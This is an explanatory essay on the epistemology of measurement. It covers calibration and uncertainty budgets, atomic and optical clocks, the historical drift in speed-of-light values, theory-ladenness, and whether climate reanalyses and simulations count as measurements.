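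If accuracy belongs to inferences, comparing raw readings is a poor way to assess it. Venner quotes Tal as holding that people evaluate accuracy through "coherence among models" and not through correlations among indications. Suppose the steel part reads 25.06 and another nylon part reads 25.07. After correction, the estimates are 25.00 mm and 24.99 mm, so the part with the larger reading has the smaller estimated length. Tal argues against the representational theory of measurement on the ground that outcomes need not preserve the order of the indications. A defender can reply that the theory always mapped lengths to numbers, so it never required the order of uncorrected readings to be preserved. The reply seems fair, but it means the theory doesn't help someone who has only the readings.

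Every model used in these corrections also simplifies. The technician's equation assumes the part is equally warm throughout and the jaws are perfectly rigid. In the talk *A Model-Based Epistemology of Measurement*, Tal (2013) calls such idealizations "intentional distortions" and acknowledges that they appear to threaten accuracy. They also make comparison possible. A workshop at 17 °C and another at 30 °C can compare their parts because both calculate the length at exactly 20 °C, a temperature neither part had.

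### Combining the uncertainties

The technician still has to estimate how far off the 24.98 mm might be. The *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM, which the JCGM publishes alongside the VIM, gives the usual method. Write the outcome as a function *f* of inputs *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on. If the errors in the inputs are independent of one another,

*u*² = Σ(∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ)² *u*²(*x*ᵢ)

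Here *x*ᵢ is any one of the inputs, such as the reading or the temperature, and *u*(*x*ᵢ) is its *standard uncertainty*, the uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. The partial derivative ∂*f*/∂*x*ᵢ is how much the outcome changes per unit change in that input, with the other inputs held fixed. The Σ adds up the terms for all the inputs, and *u* is the standard uncertainty of the outcome.

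For the nylon part, *f* is the temperature-corrected equation solved for *L*. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three of its inputs are uncertain:

| Input | Standard uncertainty | Change in *L* per unit of input | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.010 mm | 0.997 mm per mm | 0.0100 mm |
| Offset | 0.005 mm | −0.997 mm per mm | 0.0050 mm |
| Temperature | 2 °C | −0.00195 mm per °C | 0.0039 mm |

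Squaring the contributions, adding them and taking the square root gives

*u* = √(0.0100² + 0.0050² + 0.0039²) ≈ 0.012 mm

The result is therefore 24.981 ± 0.012 mm, and the true value has a probability of about 68% of lying in that range if the errors follow a bell curve. Adding the contributions directly would give 0.019 mm, which overstates the uncertainty because independent errors partly cancel on average. Squaring the contributions also makes the largest one dominate the total. Halving the temperature's uncertainty would lower *u* only to 0.011 mm, but halving the reading's uncertainty would lower it to 0.008 mm, so the technician should take more readings before buying a better thermometer.

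Some of these figures come from statistics, such as the scatter of repeated readings. Others come from certificates, handbooks or experience. The GUM treats both kinds alike once they are expressed as standard deviations. In the MSC Direct example, the gauge block's specification is ±0.40 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter). If every value within those limits is equally likely, dividing 0.40 by √3 gives a standard uncertainty of about 0.23 micrometers.

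Real uncertainty budgets have more rows, such as one for how much expansion varies between grades of nylon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that corrections also add uncertainties of their own, which people assess with further experiments and assumptions. The formula is an approximation that works when *f* is nearly a straight line over the range of plausible inputs.

The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose someone measures three parts with this caliper and adds up the lengths. An error in the offset shifts all three lengths in the same direction, so it contributes 3 × 0.005 = 0.015 mm to the uncertainty of the total. Treating it as three independent errors would give only about 0.009 mm. For such cases, the GUM has a formula with an extra term for each pair of linked inputs. The slope and offset of the caliper's line are also linked, since both come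 from the same three blocks, and the budget above avoids the extra term only because it treats the slope as exact.

### Where the blocks get their lengths

Venner complains that Tal's example starts with "gauge blocks of known lengths" without explaining how those lengths are known. They are usually known from earlier calibrations. A commercial laboratory compares the workshop's blocks with its own master blocks, and a national laboratory measures the master blocks by *interferometry*, which expresses length in wavelengths of light. The wavelength is calculated from the light's frequency and the speed of light, whose fixed value defines the meter.

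A result is *traceable* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference such as the definition of a unit. Every calibration in the chain adds uncertainty. Suppose the master block has a standard uncertainty of 0.02 micrometers, comparing the workshop's block with it adds 0.10, and measuring a part with the caliper adds 12. The workshop's block has an uncertainty of √(0.02² + 0.10²), or about 0.102 micrometers, but the uncertainty for the part is still about 12.0 micrometers. Buying a better block would barely reduce it.

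Gauge blocks have been the main way of passing on length traceability for over a century, partly because they provide very high accuracy at low cost (Doiron, 2008, *Gauge Blocks*). Doiron nevertheless calls them "a zombie technology" because newer long-range sensors can work without master gauges.

Traceability is harder to achieve outside engineering. In a medical laboratory, technicians calibrate a test with a material containing a known concentration of a substance, then use the resulting curve to estimate the concentration in a patient's sample. *Calibration*, a paper on medical laboratories with the same main title as Tal's, reports that calibration chains leading to a primary reference are still not common in clinical practice. Without a shared reference, two hospitals can each follow their calibration curves correctly and still give the same patient different results.

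A calibration chain may become unsound over time because caliper jaws wear and even steel blocks slowly change length, so NIST's gauge block handbook includes an appendix on drift. NIST's *Type A evaluations for calibration designs* explains that uncertainty calculations used to treat the comparing instrument's imprecision as the main source of random error. As instruments became more precise, other variations became visible, and evaluations now have to include changes in the measurement process over time. In a workshop, a technician can measure the same block every week and recalibrate the caliper when the reading shifts by more than the usual scatter.

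Phillips, Estler and colleagues (2001), in *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept*, emphasize defining the measurand and stating the conditions under which the calibration results are valid. If a calibration certificate covers 18 to 22 °C, someone working at 30 °C knows to apply a correction, state a larger uncertainty or recalibrate.

These precautions don't fully resolve the worry, because they address only influences that someone has identified or that happen to vary during the checks. For example, a technician who remeasures a steel block every week will learn a lot about the caliper but nothing about how nylon behaves.

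### When the measurand is vague

The nylon calculation left out the effect of moisture. Nylon absorbs water from the air and swells by around half a percent between a completely dry state and ordinary indoor humidity. On a 25 mm part, that is about 0.12 mm, or ten times the uncertainty in the budget.

Whether this makes the result of 24.981 ± 0.012 mm wrong depends on the measurand. If the engineer wants the part's length at 20 °C and at the workshop's humidity, and the part has been there long enough to settle, the result is still valid. If the engineer wants the dry length, someone has to dry the part or correct for the swelling. If the drawing specifies only "length at 20 °C", any value within a range of about 0.12 mm satisfies the description.

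*Definitional uncertainty* is the component of uncertainty that comes from a vague or incomplete definition of the measurand. A better instrument can't reduce it, and no measurement of that measurand can have a smaller uncertainty. For example, a person's body mass can easily vary by a kilogram over a day of eating and drinking, so a definition that doesn't specify when to measure it is incomplete.

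Specifying the humidity on the drawing would reduce the definitional uncertainty, but someone would then have to control the humidity or measure it with another instrument that needs calibrating. The two ends of the part are probably not perfectly parallel either, so the drawing might also have to specify where to measure. Engineers usually stop adding details when the remaining vagueness is small compared with the error they can tolerate. For a spacer that only has to fit a gap to within half a millimeter, "length at 20 °C" is more detail than they need.

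## How can accuracy be judged when the true value is unknown?

The instruments at the top of a calibration chain cannot be checked against anything more accurate. They can be compared with one another, but instruments with the same error will agree on a wrong answer, as Pouillet's thermometers did about the freezing point of mercury. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore asks why agreement among inaccurate measurements should be a sign of truth.

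Clocks are a good test of this, because people can measure time more accurately than any other physical quantity.

### Closeness to what?

The official definition of accuracy, closeness to the true value, is *error-based*. JCGM's note on *measurement accuracy* records a second usage, closeness among the values that people attribute to the measurand, which philosophers call *uncertainty-based*. If only masses between 71.9 and 72.1 kilograms are reasonable given everything known about a hospital scale and its reading, the measurement outcome is accurate to that extent, without being compared with a true mass. In this sense, scatter between repeated readings is one source of inaccuracy, along with imperfect corrections and vague definitions.

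Tal's *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (2011) distinguishes five senses of "measurement accuracy". Pronskikh (2020), in *Measurement Problems*, explains each of them, and a medical thermometer can illustrate all five:

| Sense | What has to agree | The thermometer is accurate if |
|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical | the measured value and the true value | it shows nearly the patient's real temperature |
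| Epistemic | the values one can reasonably attribute to the quantity | the evidence leaves only a narrow range, such as 38.1 to 38.3 °C |
| Operational | the measured value and a standard | it matches a laboratory's reference thermometer |
| Comparative | results from different methods | it agrees with other kinds of thermometer |
| Pragmatic | the result and the needs of its user | it separates people with a fever from people without one |

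Pronskikh thinks these are aspects of accuracy rather than separate meanings, since one measurement can have several of them. He also points out that the epistemic sense is limited, because if every measurement contains the same unnoticed systematic error, the spread of the results shows only their precision. So the uncertainty-based definition avoids mentioning a true value, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared errors, and someone still has to show that the range is reasonable.

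### The undisturbed atom

Until the mid-twentieth century, people defined the second as a fraction of the day, but the Earth's rotation turned out to be uneven. From 1960 they based it on the Earth's orbit around the Sun, which is steadier but slow to observe. Since 1967 the definition has relied on caesium-133, whose outermost electron can be in either of two states with slightly different energies. Microwaves of exactly the right frequency move the atom from one state to the other. A second is the time this radiation takes to complete 9,192,631,770 cycles.

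In the 1950s, astronomers and physicists compared a caesium clock with the astronomical second and measured 9,192,631,770 cycles per second, give or take 20. Metrologists then defined the new second as exactly that many cycles, so that it would match the old one as closely as anyone could tell.

The definition applies to an undisturbed atom at rest at absolute zero. No laboratory has such an atom, because real atoms move, collide, sit in magnetic fields and absorb heat radiation from the walls. *Caesium Seconds* (2020), a philosophy course blog, therefore asks whether any actual clock measures time.

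The best caesium clocks are *fountains*. Lasers slow a cloud of atoms almost to a standstill, then toss it upward. The cloud passes through a chamber filled with microwaves, rises about a meter, and falls back through it. Detectors count how many atoms have changed state, and the operators tune the microwaves until this number peaks. According to NIST, the atoms in older "hot" clocks moved at around 130 meters per second, which left little time to observe them. An atom in a fountain spends half a second or more between its two passes, so the peak is much narrower.

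The frequency at the peak still belongs to a disturbed atom, so the operators have to work out what an undisturbed one would have done. Clock scientists usually give the size of each effect as a fraction of the frequency. One part in 10¹⁶ is about a millionth of a cycle per second, or one second in 300 million years. Typical effects look like this:

| Departure from the definition | Shift, in parts in 10¹⁶ | How the operators find it |
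|---|---|---|
| Altitude of 1,650 meters (Boulder, Colorado) | +1,800 | relativity theory and a survey of the height |
| Magnetic field of 0.1 microtesla | +460 | a second caesium transition that is more sensitive to the field |
| Heat radiation at 27 °C | −170 | thermometers and atomic theory |
| Collisions between caesium atoms | depends on density | runs at several densities |
| Imperfect microwaves | usually small | runs at several microwave powers |

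The altitude shift, relative to the agreed reference of sea level, comes from the same weakening of gravity that speeds up GPS clocks. The operators apply the magnetic field deliberately to separate the transition they want from its neighbors.

### Extrapolating to zero density

Collisions between atoms shift the frequency of an atomic fountain clock. To estimate this shift, operators run the clock at two cloud densities and extrapolate in a straight line to zero density, which works because the shift is nearly proportional to density. They extrapolate because they can't calculate the shift accurately enough from theory or run the clock without atoms.

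Suppose, with invented numbers, that the operators compare the fountain with a hydrogen maser, an oscillator that holds a steady rate for days. With a thin cloud, the fountain's frequency is 8 parts in 10¹⁶ below the maser's. With a cloud four times as dense, it is 20 parts below. Three extra units of density lowered the frequency by 12 parts, so each unit lowers it by 4. Removing the last unit gives

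*y*(zero) = −8 + 4 = −4

The undisturbed frequency is therefore 4 parts below the maser's, a value that the operators never observed.

The extrapolation increases the uncertainty. If each of the two results has an independent standard uncertainty of 2 parts, the usual formula for combining uncertainties gives about 2.7 parts for the extrapolated one. Longer runs would reduce this uncertainty but would not correct an error in the density ratio, which the operators infer from the brightness of the cloud. If the dense cloud was really 3.6 times as dense as the thin one, the right answer is about −3.4, and every repetition would be wrong by the same 0.6 parts.

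### An uncertainty budget

Liquid nitrogen chills the microwave chamber and flight tube of NIST-F2, a fountain clock in Boulder, to about 80 kelvins. The frequency shift from heat radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, so the chilling reduces it from about 170 parts in 10¹⁶ to 0.9. In the clock's first published evaluation, from 2014, Heavner and colleagues put the combined uncertainty of all the corrections at 1.1 parts in 10¹⁶. Imperfect microwaves accounted for most of it, while altitude contributed about 0.3 parts and heat radiation about 0.05.

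These figures cover systematic effects. Random variation during the most recent run, in August 2013, added 4.4 parts, so the total was

√(1.1² + 4.4²) ≈ 4.5 parts in 10¹⁶

NIST advertised that the clock would neither gain nor lose a second in about 300 million years, which corresponds to the 1.1. The total uncertainty from that run would give about 70 million years. *Accuracy of the NPL caesium fountain clock further improved* (*Phys.org*, 2014) reported that a British fountain clock had gone from one second in 138 million years to one in 158 million. Such figures are calculated from an uncertainty budget, not observed, so they are only as reliable as the budget's list of effects.

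### When agreement is evidence

Tal's answer to the puzzle starts from these budgets. Teller's *Measurement Accuracy Realism* quotes a condition that Tal stated in 2012. When the same quantity is measured in several sufficiently different ways, the uncertainties are adequate if and only if the outcomes agree within them and the uncertainties come from appropriate models of each process, judged by the best current theory. Philosophers call this kind of agreement *robustness*.

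Both halves of the condition are necessary. Without the models, anyone could make two clocks agree by declaring a huge uncertainty for each. The comparison is needed because it can reveal an effect that nobody had thought of.

Heat radiation shows why the processes also have to be different. For years, most fountains ran near room temperature, and their operators used nearly the same calculated correction for the radiation. In 2004, physicists in Turin measured a shift about a sixth smaller than the accepted one. If they were right, all those fountains were wrong in the same direction by nearly 30 parts in 10¹⁶, several times their stated uncertainties. Comparing the fountains with one another could not have revealed this error. In 2014, physicists compared three fountains that ran at different temperatures, including NIST-F2, for which the correction is almost zero. A wrong correction would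 have made the warm and cold clocks disagree, so their agreement supported the accepted value.

### How many clocks make one time

Laboratories use fountain clocks mostly to check other clocks. The time that people use is based on several hundred atomic clocks, which run continuously in laboratories around the world, each at a slightly different rate. The laboratories compare them through satellite signals and send the results to the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) near Paris. The BIPM averages the results, giving more weight to the clocks that are easier to predict.

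A predictable clock can still be wrong. Suppose one clock gains exactly 50 nanoseconds every day, while another gains 4 nanoseconds one day and loses 6 the next. The second clock stays closer to the right time, but the first is more useful because the BIPM can subtract its steady gain. The BIPM also limits each clock's weight so that one very good clock can't dominate the average.

The average could still drift, so the BIPM compares its rate with that of fountains and other primary standards, and steers it to match them. The result is International Atomic Time (TAI). Adding leap seconds, which keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation, gives Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), the basis of civil time. The BIPM publishes the results only after the fact, so a laboratory that displays UTC in real time is displaying a prediction. Parker (2012), in *The uncertainty in the realization and dissemination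 of the SI second*, found that the primary standards, the continuously running clocks and the links between laboratories each added a similar uncertainty, around 5 parts in 10¹⁶.

This procedure looks circular because the BIPM judges a clock's predictability by comparing the clock with an average that includes it. A skeptic might say that world time is stable only because metrologists give less weight to clocks that disagree with the average.

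In *Making Time* (2016), Tal argues that the stability is partly legislated and partly discovered. Metrologists legislate when they choose which clocks to include, how to model them and how to limit their weights. But they can't legislate away the differences that remain after the corrections. If they decreed that a poor set of clocks ran evenly, comparison with the fountains would show that it didn't. When metrologists find such discrepancies, they revise their models or rebuild their clocks, then compare again. *Caesium Seconds* quotes Tal's phrase for this process, "interlocking steps of legislation and empirical discovery".

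Tal goes further and holds that UTC doesn't estimate anything independent of the people who make it. It is "an abstract artefact in its own right", which they try to keep stable. This is convincing for the time of day. No fact of nature makes it noon UTC, and on October 15, 2026, the General Conference on Weights and Measures voted to end leap seconds on May 20, 2027, and to raise the permitted gap between UTC and the Earth's rotation from 0.9 seconds to an hour, as 罗 (2026) reported for the Xinhua news agency in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. Tal's claim is less convincing for the rate at which UTC runs, because metrologists steer that rate toward the second as defined by an undisturbed caesium atom, whose frequency a vote can't change.

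### Optical clocks and the next second

An *optical clock* uses visible light instead of microwaves. The light in a strontium clock oscillates about 47,000 times as fast as caesium's microwaves, so it divides time much more finely. In one common design, the *optical lattice clock*, crossed laser beams hold thousands of atoms in place. Operators must correct for heat radiation, collisions and stray fields. Nicholson (2019) describes a strontium clock with an uncertainty of 2.1 parts in 10¹⁸ after these corrections, about 50 times smaller than the systematic uncertainty of NIST-F2.

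Newer clocks have uncertainties below one part in 10¹⁸. In 2025, physicists at NIST reported an uncertainty of 5.5 parts in 10¹⁹ for a clock based on a single aluminium ion. In March 2026, CGTN's *Chinese optical clock accurate to within 1 second over 30 billion years* covered a strontium clock at the University of Science and Technology of China. Particle News' *China's strontium optical clock hits redefinition threshold for the SI second* gives its uncertainty as 9.2 parts in 10¹⁹. Raising a clock by one centimeter speeds it up by about 11 parts in 10¹⁹, so at this level of uncertainty the operators have to know its height to within a centimeter.

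These figures estimate how closely each clock matches an undisturbed strontium atom or aluminium ion. They are not uncertainties in seconds, because caesium still defines the second. Converting strontium's oscillations into seconds requires its frequency in cycles per second, which physicists measured with caesium fountains to about 2 parts in 10¹⁶. This is one reason optical clocks are less accurate as timekeepers than the figures suggest. Paris Observatory's *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026) announced that a strontium clock there had calibrated International Atomic Time (TAI) from April 2025 to April 2026 with a total uncertainty of about 2 parts in 10¹⁶.

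A new definition of the second would remove this limit. BIPM's *Resolution 5* (2022) asked for proposals in 2026 on which atom or group of atoms to use, with adoption planned for 2030. Dimarcq's 2026 conference abstract, *Special Session*, confirmed the 2030 target but added that metrologists must first agree on one option and meet a list of mandatory criteria. Particle News reports that these include comparable results from at least three clocks in different laboratories that use the same transition. According to *1秒が変わる？* (2026), an article from the Japanese research institute AIST, the October conference discussed the plan, and any new second will be so close to the present one that nobody will notice the change in daily life.

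### Is there a true value at all?

Teller argues that there is usually no true value to find, whereas the discussion so far has assumed that one exists but can't be known. His reason is that our words don't pick out any one exact quantity, though he doesn't deny that nature contains such quantities.

His simplest example is the speed of sound in the Sydney Opera House at 8 p.m. on a certain day. This description leaves open whether the Opera House includes the vestibule, whether the doors are open and whether there is an audience. Sound also travels faster in warm air, and some parts of the hall are warmer than others. The speed of sound there therefore has no single value. As with the length of the nylon part, a more detailed definition narrows the range of values but never reduces it to one.

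Units have a similar problem. The definition of the second applies to an atom at absolute zero, a temperature that the laws of physics forbid. We would have to imagine a world in which such an atom could exist, but there are many such worlds and no fact about which is closest to ours. Quantities also depend on idealized theories. "Mass" plays different roles in Newton's mechanics, relativity and quantum field theory, and a future theory may change its role again.

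One could reply that the true value is an interval instead of a point, but Teller asks how anyone would fix the interval's ends. For the Opera House, he considers using every way of making the description precise, but rejects this option. For the second, he thinks nobody can even say what all the options would be.

He concludes that scientists should keep talking about true values but treat them as an idealization, like a frictionless surface. A clock's error is then the difference between its actual value and the value it would have in the simplified world our theories describe. As long as different methods agree within their uncertainties, this way of talking causes no trouble.

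A realist can accept much of this and still believe in measurement error, because a measurement can be wrong under every reasonable way of making the quantity precise. For example, the vagueness in "second" is far too small to make a clock that loses a minute a day accurate. Teller grants that units, and quantities like the speed of sound, can be treated as vague, but he thinks this doesn't help with quantities like mass in general.

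In Isaac's more modest realism, successful measurement gives limited but true knowledge of "fixed points", which are stable features of the world that don't depend on human interests. De Courtenay and Grégis tie accuracy to the correction of data, and defend it by arguing that measurement is aimed at something. The heat-radiation dispute fits their view, because the physicists were trying to find out which correction was right.

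### When the speed of light moved

In 1926, Albert Michelson measured the speed of light by timing a beam between two mountains in California, and got 299,796 kilometers per second, give or take 4. Over the next fifteen years, other results came out lower:

| Published | Experimenters | Method | Result (km/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Karolus and Mittelstaedt | electric shutter | 299,778 |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | rotating mirror | 299,774 |
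| 1937 | Anderson | electric shutter | 299,771 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | electric shutter | 299,768 |
| 1941 | Anderson | electric shutter | 299,776 |

Most of these measurements of the speed of light had stated margins of around 10 km/s, and they agreed well within those margins. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge, who compiled the best values of physical constants, recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s and wrote that the value had finally settled down. At least one writer had suggested that light was slowing down.

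In 1947 Louis Essen used a different method and got about 299,792 kilometers per second. He found the frequency at which microwaves resonate in a metal cylinder and calculated their speed from that frequency and the cylinder's dimensions. Erik Bergstrand soon got nearly the same value using flashes of light sent across open country. Later measurements confirmed it, and since 1983 the speed of light has been defined as exactly 299,792.458 kilometers per second. Birge's recommendation was about 16 kilometers per second too low, four times its stated margin. Michelson's 1926 result, which had come to look like an outlier, was correct within its stated margin.

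Agreement within uncertainty was therefore poor evidence of accuracy in 1941. Four of the five experiments used the same kind of shutter, so they could easily have shared an error. Expectations may also have influenced the results, because physicists tend to keep looking for mistakes longer when their result differs from the accepted value than when it matches. The five results differ from one another by less than expected from independent errors of around 10, which fits this explanation, though overestimated uncertainties would produce the same pattern. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff found in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) that physicists had often understated their uncertainties for the speed of light and other constants.

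Tal can reply that the 1941 results failed his condition because the methods were not different enough. That seems right, but it is much easier to see now, and a physicist in 1941 could have called the rotating mirror and the electric shutter different methods. Essen's result was stronger evidence because he used microwaves in a cylinder, with no shutter, mirror or timing of a beam over a distance, so most of the errors that could have affected the earlier experiments could not affect his.

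## If measurement depends on theory, can it still test theory?

Louis Essen needed Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism to calculate the speed of light from his microwave measurements. Almost every measurement depends on some theory in this way. Philosophers call such measurements *theory-laden*. But scientists also use measurements to test theories, and a test seems worthless if they have to assume the theory they are testing to calculate the result.

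In 1989, Allan Franklin and colleagues gave an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Suppose someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand as they get hotter. If an iron rod lengthens while the mercury rises, the tester has seen two materials expand together. To conclude that the rod got hotter, the tester has to assume that mercury expands with heat, which is an instance of the hypothesis being tested.

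Franklin and colleagues reply that the tester can calibrate the mercury thermometer against one that works differently. A constant-volume gas thermometer holds gas in a rigid vessel and indicates temperature by the gas's pressure, so it doesn't rely on expansion. The vessel does expand slightly, but near the freezing point of water, the volume of an ordinary glass vessel grows by less than 0.003% per degree, while the gas's pressure rises by about 0.37%. Ignoring the vessel's expansion would change a measured temperature difference by less than 1%.

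This reply works when someone is testing a single hypothesis and has an instrument that doesn't assume it. The gas thermometer still assumes that pressure rises with temperature, which a skeptic could question next. The reply also doesn't cover tests of a whole theory. For example, a physicist who doubts all of thermodynamics can't measure absolute temperature without relying on it, because thermodynamics defines the absolute scale.

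### Duhem and Kuhn

The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, argued that testing a theory is logically more complicated in physics than in physiology. A physiologist who studies nerves can leave the theory of the thermometer to physicists, but physicists have to use physics to interpret the instruments with which they test it. Any prediction therefore follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about the instruments. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

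In September 2011, physicists in the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos, particles with almost no mass, had traveled the 730 kilometers from CERN, near Geneva, in about 60 nanoseconds less than light would take. Either the theory of relativity or the timing was wrong. Some months later, the team found a loose optical fiber that had delayed a timing signal, and after corrections the neutrinos no longer appeared to travel faster than light. The team could test the fiber without assuming anything about neutrinos. Duhem's logical point still holds, but scientists can often check the possible explanations for a conflicting result separately, even though each check relies on further assumptions.

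In 1961 the historian Thomas Kuhn went further, arguing that scientists usually accept a theory long before they can test it with numbers, and then judge new measuring methods by whether the results match the theory. One of his examples is John Dalton's law, proposed in the early 1800s, that when two elements form more than one compound, the amounts of one that combine with a fixed amount of the other are in a ratio of small whole numbers. Copper forms two oxides, for example, and the black one contains twice as much oxygen per gram of copper as the red one. But the analyses of Joseph Proust, one of the best chemists of the time, gave a ratio of about 1.47. Chemists who trusted Dalton's law treated such results as faulty and used the law to improve their methods.

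Kuhn concluded that measurement in physical science mainly serves to apply a theory more and more precisely, until persistent anomalies cause a crisis. He thought that even then, measurements count against a theory only in comparison with a rival that tries to explain the anomalies.

The chemists had limited freedom to correct results until they fit, because each element has one atomic weight, which must fit all of its compounds. With 20 elements and 200 compounds, a chemist can adjust 20 numbers but has to account for 200 results, so a false law would probably fail somewhere. This limits the kind of bias that may have kept measured values of the speed of light too low before Essen.

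Measurements that relied on Dalton's law also conflicted with William Prout's 1815 suggestion that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas began his measurements almost fully convinced that Prout was right, but by 1860 he had rejected the idea, partly because he repeatedly found chlorine's atomic weight to be near 35.5. Nobody could explain that figure until physicists discovered isotopes about half a century later, so Stas's results counted against Prout with little help from a rival theory. Kuhn seems right about how chemists came to trust their methods, but wrong if he meant that the methods could then only confirm what chemists believed.

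### Theory as a precondition of evidence

Theory-ladenness, the dependence of observation on theory, alarmed philosophers of Kuhn's generation because the logical positivists, an influential earlier school, had wanted to separate purely observational language from theoretical language. *The Terminal Obsession* (2025), a draft chapter on empiricism, traces the lasting difficulty to the demand for a strict division between what comes from experience and what doesn't.

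Most later writers have dropped that demand and hold that measurements need some theory to be evidence at all. Someone who knew nothing about heat could record the height of a mercury column every hour for a year, but the list would not be evidence of anything in particular. To use it, they would need to know something about temperature, such as what raises it and what else changes with it.

Adding theory can also make a measurement more accurate. The philosopher Wendy Parker (2016), in *Reanalyses and Observations*, gives the example of a rain gauge. Wind carries some of the rain past the opening, so meteorologists correct the reading with an equation that includes the wind speed and whether rain or snow is falling. Suppose a gauge collects 8 millimeters in a wind that lets it catch only 80% of the rain. The corrected result is 8 / 0.8 = 10 millimeters. A model with less theory, which assumes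 that the gauge catches all the rain, would give 8 millimeters, which is 2 millimeters too low.

The correction could be wrong, but hydrologists can test it by setting a second gauge in a pit, with its rim at ground level, where the wind has little effect. The correction doesn't depend on any assumption about whether a region's rainfall has increased over the past century, so hydrologists can still use corrected readings to test whether it has.

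A theory used to correct measurements can still fail a test that uses the corrected results. For example, the operators of the fountain clock in Boulder rely on relativity to correct for altitude. If relativity were wrong about the effect of altitude, the corrected clock would disagree with corrected clocks near sea level. But comparing results can't reveal a false assumption that shifts them all equally, as the disputed heat-radiation correction could have done in room-temperature fountain clocks.

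### Measuring air that no thermometer touched

What Tal calls the problem of *observational grounding* is how much contact a measurement needs with the object being measured, given how much theory can contribute. Weather records are a hard case because climate scientists often want to know the air temperature at a past time and place where nobody had a thermometer.

They estimate it by *data assimilation*, which combines a weather model's forecast with the available observations. A *reanalysis* uses the same model to repeat this every few hours over decades of past weather, producing values for a grid of points covering the globe. Parker notes that researchers often call these values "observations" and use them to evaluate climate models.

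A small example with invented numbers shows the basic calculation. The forecast for a weather station is 12 °C, with a standard uncertainty of 2 °C. The station's thermometer gives 10 °C, with an uncertainty of 1 °C. The best estimate moves from the forecast toward the thermometer by the fraction

2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8

so it is 12 − 0.8 × 2 = 10.4 °C.

A village 100 kilometers away has no thermometer. Its forecast is 11 °C, also with an uncertainty of 2 °C. Suppose the forecast's errors at the two places have a correlation of 0.5, so that when the forecast is too warm at the station, it tends to be too warm at the village too. The fraction for the village is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, and the estimate is 11 − 0.4 × 2 = 10.2 °C. The station's thermometer reduces the uncertainty at the village only slightly, from 2 °C to about 1.8 °C. The estimate also depends on the correlation of 0.5, which scientists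 can't check directly without a thermometer in the village.

Parker considers several reasons to deny that such estimates are like ordinary observations and finds most of them weak. The estimates depend on theoretical calculation, but so does the corrected rain-gauge reading. They also depend on forecasts, which can be accurate. Although the observations alone don't determine a unique state of the atmosphere, scientists also fill gaps in ordinary temperature maps by interpolating from stations that may be far away.

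Parker thinks the serious difference is that scientists often don't know how accurate the estimates are. A thermometer manufacturer can compare its product with a standard and tell buyers that readings are good to within, say, 0.15 °C. Nobody has an accurate reference for the whole atmosphere, and many reanalyses come without uncertainty estimates. Since metrologists consider a result incomplete without one, Parker concludes that many reanalysis results are incomplete as measurements.

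One exception is the Twentieth Century Reanalysis, which covers 1871 to 2011 and includes uncertainties. It used barometer readings and sea-surface temperatures, but no thermometer readings from stations on land. In 2013, Gilbert Compo and colleagues compared its land temperatures with the station records. The two showed fairly similar warming, which is impressive because the reanalysis was made without the station records. But the differences were somewhat larger than the stated uncertainties could explain, so those uncertainties, particularly the reanalysis's, were probably too small.

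A reanalysis can be accurate overall and still have large local errors. *Comments on "Reanalyses and Observations"* (Hoffman, Privé and Bourassa, 2017) cites studies in which reanalyses contained only about half of the observed polar lows, small hurricane-like storms at high latitudes. Reanalyses also made weak winds over the ocean too strong and strong winds too weak. These errors arise partly because a grid value represents an average over a large volume of air, while a thermometer or wind gauge responds to the air around it. Hoffman and colleagues compare a direct measurement to a fossil and a reanalysis to a computer animation of a dinosaur, based partly on fossils and partly on physics. They also doubt that one published uncertainty can serve every user, because someone choosing a site for a wind farm and someone testing a climate model need different things from the same wind data.

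### Can a simulation be a measurement?

Margaret Morrison argued in 2009 that some computer simulations have the same standing as experimental measurements. Her argument starts with a pendulum, which people can use to measure *g*, the acceleration due to gravity. If *ℓ* is the pendulum's length and *T* is the time it takes to swing back and forth once, then for very small swings

*g* = 4π²*ℓ* / *T*²

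If a pendulum 1.000 meter long takes 2.010 seconds to swing back and forth, the simple pendulum formula gives *g*, the acceleration due to gravity, as 9.77 meters per second squared. But if the pendulum swings 10 degrees to either side, each full swing takes about 0.19% longer than the formula assumes, and correcting for this raises *g* to 9.81. Air resistance and the weight of the string require corrections too. Morrison argues that the models behind these corrections function as measuring instruments, because nobody can get a realistic value of *g* without them, and that simulations can too. Humphreys (2016), in *Models, Mathematics, and Measurement*, reports that Morrison's later book presents simulations as inseparable from parts of modern experimental science.

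In *Is computer simulation changing the face of experimentation?*, Giere (2009) accepts her premises but rejects the conclusion. An experiment can change people's confidence in a model because the apparatus interacts with the thing the model describes. A simulation doesn't interact with that thing, so running it only shows what the model implies.

In *Models*, Boge objects that something can be indispensable for measuring without being a measuring instrument. He imagines a clairvoyant physicist who knows in advance what state a system will be in and sets a dial to match. The dial is always right, but it measures nothing, because the system doesn't cause it to move.

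Boge also discusses an example Parker uses, in which a cool thermometer cools a small cup of tea. Suppose the thermometer starts at 20 °C and settles at 78 °C, and warming it by one degree takes 2% as much heat as warming the tea by one degree. Before the thermometer went in, the tea was at about 78 + 0.02 × 58 = 79.2 °C. If a computer simulation does this calculation, Parker counts its output as a measurement outcome. Boge replies that only the thermometer responds to the tea, and that the computer helps people draw an inference.

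Giordani and Mari (2026), in *Measurement and simulation*, similarly conclude that a simulation can be part of the computation in an indirect measurement but is not a kind of measurement. They argue that if using a quantity's value at one time to calculate its value at another counted as measurement, people could measure things that don't exist, and there would be no distinction between measurement and prediction.

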